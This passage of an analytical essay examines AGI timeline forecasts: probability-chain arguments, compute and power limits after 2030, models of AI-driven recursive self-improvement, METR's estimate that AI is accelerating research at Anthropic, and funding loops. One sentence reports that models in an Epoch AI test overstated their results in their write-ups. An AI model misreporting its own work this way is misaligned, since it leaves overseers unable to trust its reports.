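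This estimate is even rougher than the one from revenue. It depends on a figure for the brain that other writers put at least 100,000 times higher, and it assumes that software will use computing power about as efficiently as a brain does.

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026). That is five years earlier than the date Erdil gave in 2025 and close to the result of rerunning his revenue method. His main disagreement with people who expect AGI sooner is still about whether AI can speed up AI research enormously without more chips. In 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would accelerate tenfold in this way within a decade. He now gives a 10–20% chance of a similar jump within three years. His median now falls before 2046,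 the 20-year mark, though he could still give a substantial chance to later dates.

### Multiplying the chances of ten steps

A trend can also break for reasons unrelated to revenue. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) listed ten things they thought had to go right, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

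By their strict standard, AI had to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than a person would cost, and companies had to be using it on a large scale.

| Step, by 2043 | Chance if the earlier steps succeed | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
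| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry builds enough chips and power plants | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail AGI | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail AGI | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail AGI | 90% | 0.42% |
| A depression does not derail AGI | 95% | 0.40% |

The multiplication is valid if each figure is the chance of a step succeeding given that all the earlier ones have succeeded. Otherwise, the result can be far off. Suppose ten steps each have an 80% chance of success when considered alone. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, if they are independent, but 80% if they have a common cause and always succeed or fail together.

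Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew this, so for a world on its way to AGI they assumed faster construction of chip factories and cheaper chips than they otherwise would have, but also higher risks of war and regulation. They also conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". It is hard to adjust the figures far enough, because the steps share causes that are easy to overlook.

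An early breakthrough in algorithms would improve the odds of nearly every other step. If developers find the algorithms in 2030, industry has 13 years to build the chips before 2043, and there are fewer years in which a war or a depression could intervene. The probabilities of the paper's last five steps multiply to 38%, so the authors saw a 62% chance that something would derail AGI even if all the technology worked. Spread evenly over the 20 years from 2023 to 2043, that risk is only about 22% in any five-year period.

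Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also give too low a result because it leaves out ways around a step. Efficient software can make up for expensive chips. An AI that needs fewer calculations is cheaper to run and needs fewer chip factories, so running costs and chip supply depend largely on the same unknown. AI that does only non-physical work doesn't need robots, and removing that step raises the product to 0.67%. Unlike additional required steps, alternative routes raise the overall chance of success. With five independent routes, each having a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. The paper replies that its steps are general enough to cover any route. That is fair for the algorithms, which could be of any kind, but less so for the robots.

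As of December 2026, none of the ten steps is settled in the paper's strict sense, because AI cannot yet do nearly all work and the various disasters could still happen by 2043. But for software and mathematics, developers clearly have algorithms that work, and they can train a model much faster than a person can become an expert.

The step that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the lowest odds, getting running costs low enough, also looks much more likely now. Their best guide to the computing power AGI would need was the human brain, which they estimated at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second. At that rate, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 matched between four and 40 people. Yet a year later, AI agents were taking on whole software projects for paying customers. They had allowed for AGI needing anywhere from 10,000 times less computing power than a brain to 10,000 times more,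 and the evidence suggests that the work AI can already do needs an amount at the low end of that range or below it.

Suppose a reader now gave 95% to the algorithms, 90% to fast learning and 80% each to running costs and chip supply, dropped the requirement for robots and kept the other five figures. The product would be 21%, about fifty times the original answer. The technical steps alone would have a 55% chance, and regulation, war and the other possible derailments would account for the rest of the reduction. The argument can still support a late date, but it would then depend more on whether events or governments will stop AGI than on whether AGI is technically possible in time.

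### Whether AI lacks an essential ability

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave low odds to fast learning. A related argument is that current AI lacks an ability that more computing power cannot supply. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) argued that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little experience, and put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in 1,000.

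Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. After studying human games, AlphaStar practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much. Some leading players thought they had learned to beat AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly, while it could not learn from them. Bouchard argues that most jobs keep changing in the same way, and that some, such as psychotherapy, have hardly any recordings from which an AI could learn.

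Parts of this case have already failed. In November 2025 Bouchard asked why no language model had produced a correct new idea in any scientific field, and took this as a sign that scaling would not help. Six months later an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Bouchard also cited Toby Ord's calculation that increasing reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already had would take five times the world's electricity. Models have improved greatly without an increase of that size. Wiblin recalls how quickly the programmer Andrej Karpathy changed his mind. In October 2025 Karpathy said that AI agents would need another decade to work. Two months later he tried some new ones and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

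The narrower claim that AI cannot learn a job by doing it seems to have held up better, given AI's poor results in July on AA-Briefcase, which simulates office work. On Patel's podcast, Kokotajlo replied that limits such as the need for huge amounts of data would "melt away" once AI had fully automated AI research. If he is right, the inability to learn on the job would delay AGI only until then. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that many sceptics remain, though Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

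Other candidates for the missing ability are reliability and visual perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests both with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants (Faisal, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, 2026).

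The five best of the 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest at 92.4%. Kelly and colleagues argue that this consistency is what matters for automated or critical work, because people can hand such work to a model only if they are confident it will not fail.

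Most of the fall from about 97% to 86% follows from asking for several right answers in a row. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 0.97⁴, or 89%, chance of getting four answers right. For the same reason, a small error rate could ruin a long job. The chance of completing 100 such steps without a mistake is only 5%. But an agent that notices its mistakes can correct them, which helps explain how models finish software tasks that take a person a day. Unreliability is a bigger obstacle where neither the agent nor anyone else can easily check the work.

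The exam also makes AI look less reliable than it usually is on easy questions. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would seem absurd. Even so, each of the top five models solved at least one question in every family when given four tries, so they had the ability but used it inconsistently. The gap between the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding every time ranged from 80 percentage points for the least consistent of the 18 models to under 8 for the most consistent. This suggests that reliability can improve as models do, without a separate discovery.

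Vision may be harder to fix. It accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples of failures that more attempts did not fix. In one, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each said on all three attempts that two more white books would not fit on a library shelf with visible gaps. Elorian chose its examples to illustrate failures, so they do not show how common such mistakes are. Many remote jobs also involve little visual judgement, although an AI that cannot read diagrams reliably could not replace an architect.

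Neither test covers learning on the job. Every question in Humanity's First Exam stands alone, so a model never has to remember a correction from last week or work out how a particular office does things. This kind of learning is still the most plausible missing ability, but even if AI lacks it, we can't infer from that when AGI will arrive. Bouchard writes that nobody knows when researchers will solve such problems, and that it could be soon or take more than a century. That uncertainty supports a wide range of dates and is hard to reconcile with putting the chance of AGI by 2032 below 1 in 1,000.

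## Models of slower computing growth and of AI-run research

AI still lacks some abilities, such as learning on the job, and how soon it gains them depends on how fast AI research moves. Research has moved quickly partly because the compute it uses has multiplied every year, and that growth will probably slow by about 2030. AGI could be decades away if progress slows too, but the compute slowdown may hardly matter if AI can speed up research without extra compute.

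### Limits on compute after 2030

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The world's stock of AI computing power only tripled in 2025. OpenAI could outpace the industry because it started with a small share. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used only 15–20% of the AI compute in operation. But if two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples, they will have about 80% of the total within five years. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's.

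Speeding up the growth of the world's computing would be very expensive. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies can no longer grow by taking a larger share of computing, fourfold annual growth would require spending to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of current world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

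Epoch AI expects progress to continue, because even flat spending adds chips each year and the chips keep improving. If spending grows by 10% a year and a dollar keeps buying 30% more computing power each year, compute grows by about 43% a year in the long run. It then doubles every two years, compared with every six months recently.

Power and chip production could slow growth before money does. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined four possible limits: power, chip manufacturing, data, and the unavoidable delays inside a training run. It found that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, some 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, was probably possible by 2030, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. Epoch AI later projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips and nine gigawatts of power, the output of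 nine nuclear reactors. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that no existing industrial site uses that much, although companies could spread a training run over several sites. OpenAI's data centres had a combined 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Larger sites also take longer to build. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre, which draws about 300 megawatts, in 122 days. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a site of more than a gigawatt usually takes one to three years, and Meta's Hyperion will take four or five. If each expansion takes longer than the one before, growth slows even when the money is available.

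The limit on chip factories seems less tight. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, argues that a shortage of skilled workers makes it unlikely that factories alone could supply more than 10³⁶ calculations in total by 2034. That would still be enough for five million training runs of the size Epoch AI thought possible by 2030.

The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so repeating the growth of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years, until about 2050.

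### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much slower compute growth would delay AI. Their model has four quantities that change over time:

- Y, the time horizon at a 50% success rate
- C, the compute used for training
- E, the compute used for experiments
- A, the efficiency of algorithms, where doubling A has the same effect as doubling training compute

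The model starts from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first model, the time horizon depends only on "effective compute", the product of A and C. In the second model, the pace of algorithmic progress depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments and on how advanced algorithms already are. The parameter λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

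Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. So β times the growth rate of A must equal λ times the growth rate of E, which means A grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If experimental compute stops growing, the growth rate of A falls towards zero, because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

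Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The growth rate of Y is then γ times the sum of the growth rates of C and A. If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g, this becomes:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, which implies that γ was constant too. The time horizon's growth rate is therefore a fixed multiple of compute's growth rate. Whitfill and colleagues use about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, so the multiple is about 0.9.

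In the simplest case, the growth rate of compute halves. The time horizon doubled every seven months over those years. If compute starts taking twice as long to double, the time horizon does too, and its doubling time becomes 14 months. Going from 16-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, roughly a working month, requires 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at the old pace and 47 months at the new one.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, which stay close to the historical trend until about 2028 and then fall below it. On this path, AI reaches one-month tasks at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer because 80% success requires more progress, and more of that progress has to happen after compute growth slows.

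Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. The models in each family differ in size but share the same algorithms, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently developers had used the compute. The line flattened a little at the top. If the flattening is real, the delays are much longer, and AI reaches 50% success on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two. The researchers do not regard the test as decisive, since it covers only two families.

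The dates already look too late. According to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, or doubling roughly every three and a half months. If the best models could do 16-hour tasks in mid-2026 and the time horizon doubles every four months, they will be able to do one-month tasks in the second half of 2027, before OpenAI's planned slowdown begins.

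The faster pace is also hard to explain within the model. With a multiple of 0.9, cutting the doubling time from seven months to three and a half would require compute growth to rise from about fourfold to more than tenfold a year, and it has not risen nearly that much. Either each unit of compute now adds more to the time horizon, perhaps because of reinforcement learning, or algorithms are improving faster than experimental compute allows. Slower compute growth might still reduce the new pace in proportion. But the model failed to predict a doubling of the growth rate within months, so its projections for the 2030s are shaky.

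### The assumption that research cannot outgrow its compute

The second equation has no term for researchers, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are the scarce input. Under this assumption, a lab that added a million brilliant AI researchers but no chips would not progress any faster. They acknowledge that this rules out an acceleration driven by software alone, which Erdil also thought unlikely, and that their forecast would no longer apply if one began.

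They also tried a version in which progress depends on the number of researchers as well as on compute. In that version, halving compute growth reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, assuming that staff numbers keep growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. With the paper's figures, human and AI research labour combined would have to grow six- or sevenfold a year to fully offset the halving. No company could hire that fast, but one whose AI could do the work of researchers might reach that rate by running more copies and improving each of them.

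### The core loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) start from the possibility, set aside by Whitfill and colleagues, that better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to find better algorithms. They call this the core feedback loop and ask when it is strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and chips.

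Fully automating AI research would not be enough to guarantee this. If ideas get harder to find quickly enough, a lab staffed entirely by AI would still slow down. What matters is the product of three numbers:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by comparing growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. For the third number, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to this score, so the third number is 6.5.

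For each round of gains to exceed the last, the middle number has to be larger than 1/6.5, or about 15%. If researchers make algorithms 1% more efficient, the AI gains 0.065 points. When each point raises research effort by 15.4%, effort rises by 1%, which eventually makes algorithms another 1% more efficient, matching the original gain. If each point raises effort by less than that, the gains shrink each round and die away.

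Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity actually rises by about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over the same 16 points.

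The true figure may be lower than 9%, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If productivity had only doubled, the gain would be 4% per point. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising, since recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Their list of earlier estimates includes one in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that estimate is right and research effort only triples each year, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would already be above it. But research effort may also be growing faster, which would imply a lower return and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

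### Combining the loop with slower compute growth

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. If each point raises research effort by 9%, the product of the three numbers is 0.59. A gain from outside the loop, such as new chips, then leads to a further gain 0.59 times as large, then one 0.35 times as large, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.59), or about 2.4 times the original gain. Progress is therefore about 2.4 times as fast as it would be without the loop, but it still depends on outside inputs, and its pace halves if their growth halves.

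The two papers can therefore be combined. Suppose that from 2030 compute and staff both grow at a quarter of their earlier rate. Without help from AI, the 16 years to 2046 would bring only as much progress as four years used to.

| Research effort gained per index point | Strength of the loop | Speed compared with no AI help | Progress from 2030 to 2046, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
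| 0% | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 4% | 0.26 | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| 9% | 0.59 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| 12% | 0.78 | 4.5 | 18 |
| 15.4% or more | 1 or more | Keeps rising | No fixed limit |

At 9%, the slowdown would still be severe. Someone who thought in 2030 that AGI needed another ten years of progress at the old pace (the pace before AI gave researchers much help) could expect it to arrive after 2046. At 12%, the slowdown would disappear. These figures assume that the loop's strength stays constant and that the loop has had time to take full effect, which takes longer as the strength approaches 1. A small error in a poorly measured number could therefore change the date of AGI by several years.

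### Reasons the loop could weaken

The strength may not stay constant, because AI may quickly use up the improvements that are easiest to find. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People continued to find improvements at a cost of around $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' result came from a single run, and progress may level off later with better models.

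AI may also help with only part of the work. If training consists of two processes that cost the same and AI can improve only one, even making that process free would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the other process too.

Better algorithms may also need more compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If new ideas help mainly in larger training runs, an AI researcher with a fixed number of chips would soon run out of useful ideas. But researchers may have looked for ideas that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year.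 If they stopped getting more chips, people and AI systems could look for ideas that suit small runs, as university labs already do.

### Narrow and broad abilities

Faster AI research might not lead to AGI. Cunningham and colleagues divide AI's abilities into narrow ones, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which produce most of the value in the economy. Only the narrow abilities feed back into AI research. AI that excelled at writing code and testing small changes to a training run could improve itself quickly even if it remained poor at managing a project or dealing with a client.

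For broad abilities to speed up too, better algorithms must keep improving them. The condition for this has an additional term, which measures whether algorithms' effect on broad abilities grows or shrinks as algorithms advance. The effect could shrink if broad abilities depend on data that nobody has, such as records of thousands of managers' decisions and their results. Better algorithms would then help less and less with work like management, while AI kept improving rapidly in software, games and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

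This fits the contrast in 2026 between AI's strong results in mathematics and code and its poor results in simulated office work. It is also the most plausible way for AGI to be late without AI progress slowing. But the separation may not last. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a narrow system optimizing for benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn from very few examples, or how to update them while they are in use. Either would help with the messy work that AI now does badly.

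### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is now roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025.

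The range around this estimate is wide. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

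If METR is right, algorithmic progress at Anthropic has sped up without a matching rise in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that compute sets the pace of progress. The acceleration may not be self-sustaining, however, because a loop with a strength of 0.5, well below the threshold, would also double the speed of progress. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

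The jump in Anthropic's rate of improvement in late 2025 may be a one-off gain from reinforcement learning rather than the work of AI agents. The blogger nostalgebraist, on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited AI agents with that earlier speed-up, because they were not yet good enough. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links the earlier speed-up to reasoning models. It finds no acceleration on one of its four measures, which is based on a test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on tasks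 of that kind.

In November, OpenAI published a second set of measurements, the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

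The change may be weak evidence of AI's contribution to research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. A company can catch up like this only once. Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the Epoch index shows no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR has suggested that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, but this is only a hypothesis.

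Even so, the break matters for the argument about compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who believes that much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more of it. If gains like these continue, a chip shortage will slow AI less than the past decade suggests.

### Whether AI can do research alone

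AI has done much worse at producing new ideas by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI let two models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

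In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that other scientists had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those scientists rejected both of the agents' papers. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the test was part of CRUX, a Princeton project whose members recorded their predictions before the agents started. Two questions are a very small sample, and the scientists may have been hard on papers that competed with their own work.

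These failures are compatible with METR's estimate, because AI can greatly speed up research without being able to lead it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one model carrying out the later stages of another's training from a fairly vague instruction. Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. But those few decisions could matter most. If new approaches still come only from people, AI may work through each one faster but then have to wait for people to find the next.

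Counting code does not establish the size of the benefit. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa explains that if work other than coding were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could increase the amount of code only up to a limit. If other work takes half the time, the amount can at most double. So either other work is not a strict bottleneck at Anthropic, or much of the extra code adds little value.

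### What would have to fail

For AGI to arrive after 2046, the acceleration of AI research must end or stay narrow before AI can do most professional work, but it need not stop now. A slowdown in compute growth is the best-supported part of the case for long timelines, because spending cannot double every year for long unless AI transforms the economy that pays for it. Local opposition could bring the slowdown forward. Cunningham and colleagues report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

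A slowdown in compute would delay AGI by decades only if AI could not make up for it. Research would have to depend so heavily on experiments that extra AI researchers added little, or new ideas would have to get harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them. The agents' poor results on open-ended research are some reason to expect this, but METR's estimate for Anthropic is a reason to doubt it. Alternatively, AI could become superhuman at research on algorithms without learning to do the rest of people's jobs, but that would have to remain true for nearly twenty years while far more capable systems worked on the problem.

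Existing data cannot show whether algorithms would keep improving without more compute, because nearly all of it comes from years when compute was growing rapidly. A lab could test this by keeping one research team's compute fixed while giving the team better AI every few months. If the team's progress kept speeding up, a shortage of chips in the 2030s would no longer be a good reason to expect AGI to arrive late.

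## How funding could slow AI development

Developers need more money every year to keep increasing their compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but that outside investors still finance most of their spending. If investors become less willing to fund developers, AI development could slow before chips or electricity run short.

### The funding loop

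The funding loop is the cycle in which an AI developer's results and revenue affect how much investors will put towards its next model. The developer releases a better model, and customers pay to use it. Investors use the model and the revenue to judge what the company might earn in five or ten years. If the prospects look good, they buy shares or lend money, and the company spends the money on chips, data centres and staff to build the next model.

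Investors pay for expected growth, so good results can still disappoint them. Suppose a company has $50 billion in annual revenue, and investors value it at 20 times revenue, or $1 trillion, because they expect revenue to triple. If revenue triples and the multiple holds, the company is worth $3 trillion and can raise $150 billion by selling 5% of its shares. If revenue only doubles, investors may expect slower growth and pay only ten times revenue. The company is then still worth $1 trillion, and selling 5% raises $50 billion, a third of what it had planned on, even though its AI has improved and its revenue has doubled.

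Investors also prefer to commit money in stages. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to fund perhaps a tenfold expansion at a time and check the returns before paying for the next. They can stop at any stage, and each stage takes longer as data centres get bigger.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same risk for the whole industry. A leading training run costs about $500 million in compute, and the next generation may cost $1–10 billion. If these investments do not produce revenue, companies may cut them sharply. Training compute would then grow much more slowly than its recent rate of fivefold a year, and progress would depend more on better algorithms. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that compute can keep growing exponentially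 only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the cost.

### The loop in symbols

Cunningham and colleagues also add money to their model of the core loop. In the resulting economic loop, more capable AI raises output, output pays for compute, and compute makes AI more capable. "Output" can mean a country's GDP or one company's revenue.

Let ε(Y,C) be the percentage by which output Y rises when capability C rises by 1%, and define the other pairs in the same way. If money buys only training compute, T, the loop sustains an acceleration by itself when:

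ε(Y,C) × ε(C,T) > 1

A 1% increase in compute then eventually pays for a further increase of more than 1%. The full condition also includes the core loop and the other things money buys:

core loop + ε(Y,C) × [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)] + ε(Y,C) × ε(C,A) × [ε(Ȧ,E) + ε(Ȧ,K)] / [1 − ε(Ȧ,A)] > 1

The remaining symbols are:

- D, the data used for training
- A, the efficiency of algorithms, and Ȧ, the rate at which it improves
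- E, the compute used for experiments
- K, the compute that runs AI systems doing research

The middle term covers money spent on training models, and the last covers money spent on research. The formula assumes that compute and data grow in step with output. If better AI added nothing to output, ε(Y,C) would be zero and only the core loop would be left.

Cunningham and colleagues did not estimate this sum, but their figures allow a rough estimate. With capability measured on the Epoch index, they imply a strength of about 0.59 for the core loop and an ε(C,T) of 6.5. If the 16-point gain in Anthropic's models since early 2025 took about 15 months, revenue that triples every year would have risen fourfold in that time, or 9% per point. The training-compute part of the middle term is then 0.09 × 6.5, or 0.59. Adding the core loop's 0.59 gives a total of about 1.2, so the two loops may be strong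 enough together, although neither is alone.

If AI improved at the same pace but revenue only doubled each year, revenue would rise by 5.6% per point, the training-compute part would fall to 0.36, and the total would be 0.95. Slower revenue growth alone would end the self-sustaining acceleration.

The estimate leaves out data and research compute, which makes it too low. But it also credits all revenue growth to better models, which makes it too high, because some of that growth comes from customers discovering existing models. Revenue also cannot keep tripling for long. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $115 billion a year, and five more triplings would bring that to $28 trillion, nearly the size of the US economy. The economy may grow too slowly to pay for ever more AI research, a possibility Cunningham and colleagues call running "out of GDP."

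### If spending stopped growing

If spending stopped growing, compute would eventually grow only as fast as chips got cheaper. The amount of computing power that a dollar buys has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, Epoch AI estimates, with a 90% range of 36–66%. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts the recent growth of AI compute at 3.3-fold a year. Because growth compounds, the right comparison is between the logarithms:

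ln 3.3 / ln 1.49 = 1.19 / 0.40 ≈ 3

If progress is proportional to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, it would slow to a third of its previous rate. A time horizon that had doubled every four months would double every 12 months, or every 9 to 16 months across Epoch AI's range.

The slowdown could also be milder because growth in computing power has already eased. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If 2.5-fold growth is the starting point, progress would slow by a factor of 2.3, and the four-month doubling time would lengthen to about nine months.

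The change would also take several years. When compute grows 3.3-fold a year, 70% of it is less than a year old, so spending the same amount on chips the next year would still add a lot to the total. The table assumes that no chips wear out.

| Time since spending stopped growing | Growth in compute that year | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Before the stop | 3.3-fold | 4 months |
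| Year 1 | 2.0-fold | 7 months |
| Year 2 | 1.8-fold | 8 months |
| Year 3 | 1.6-fold | 10 months |
| Year 5 | 1.55-fold | 11 months |
| Long run | 1.49-fold | 12 months |

A crash in spending would have a faster effect. If spending halved and then stayed level, computing power would grow only about 1.5-fold in the first year. Still, spending would have to fall by a third every year to stop the amount added each year from growing.

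The price trend might not continue through a slump either. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. With fewer buyers, Nvidia might cut its large profit margins, which would make compute cheaper, or it might spend less on new designs.

With a threefold slowdown beginning in 2030, the 16 years to 2046 would bring a little over five years of progress at the old pace. The slowdown would therefore delay AGI past 2046 only if more work than that remained in 2030. If AGI had been two years away at the old pace, it would instead arrive in about 2036.

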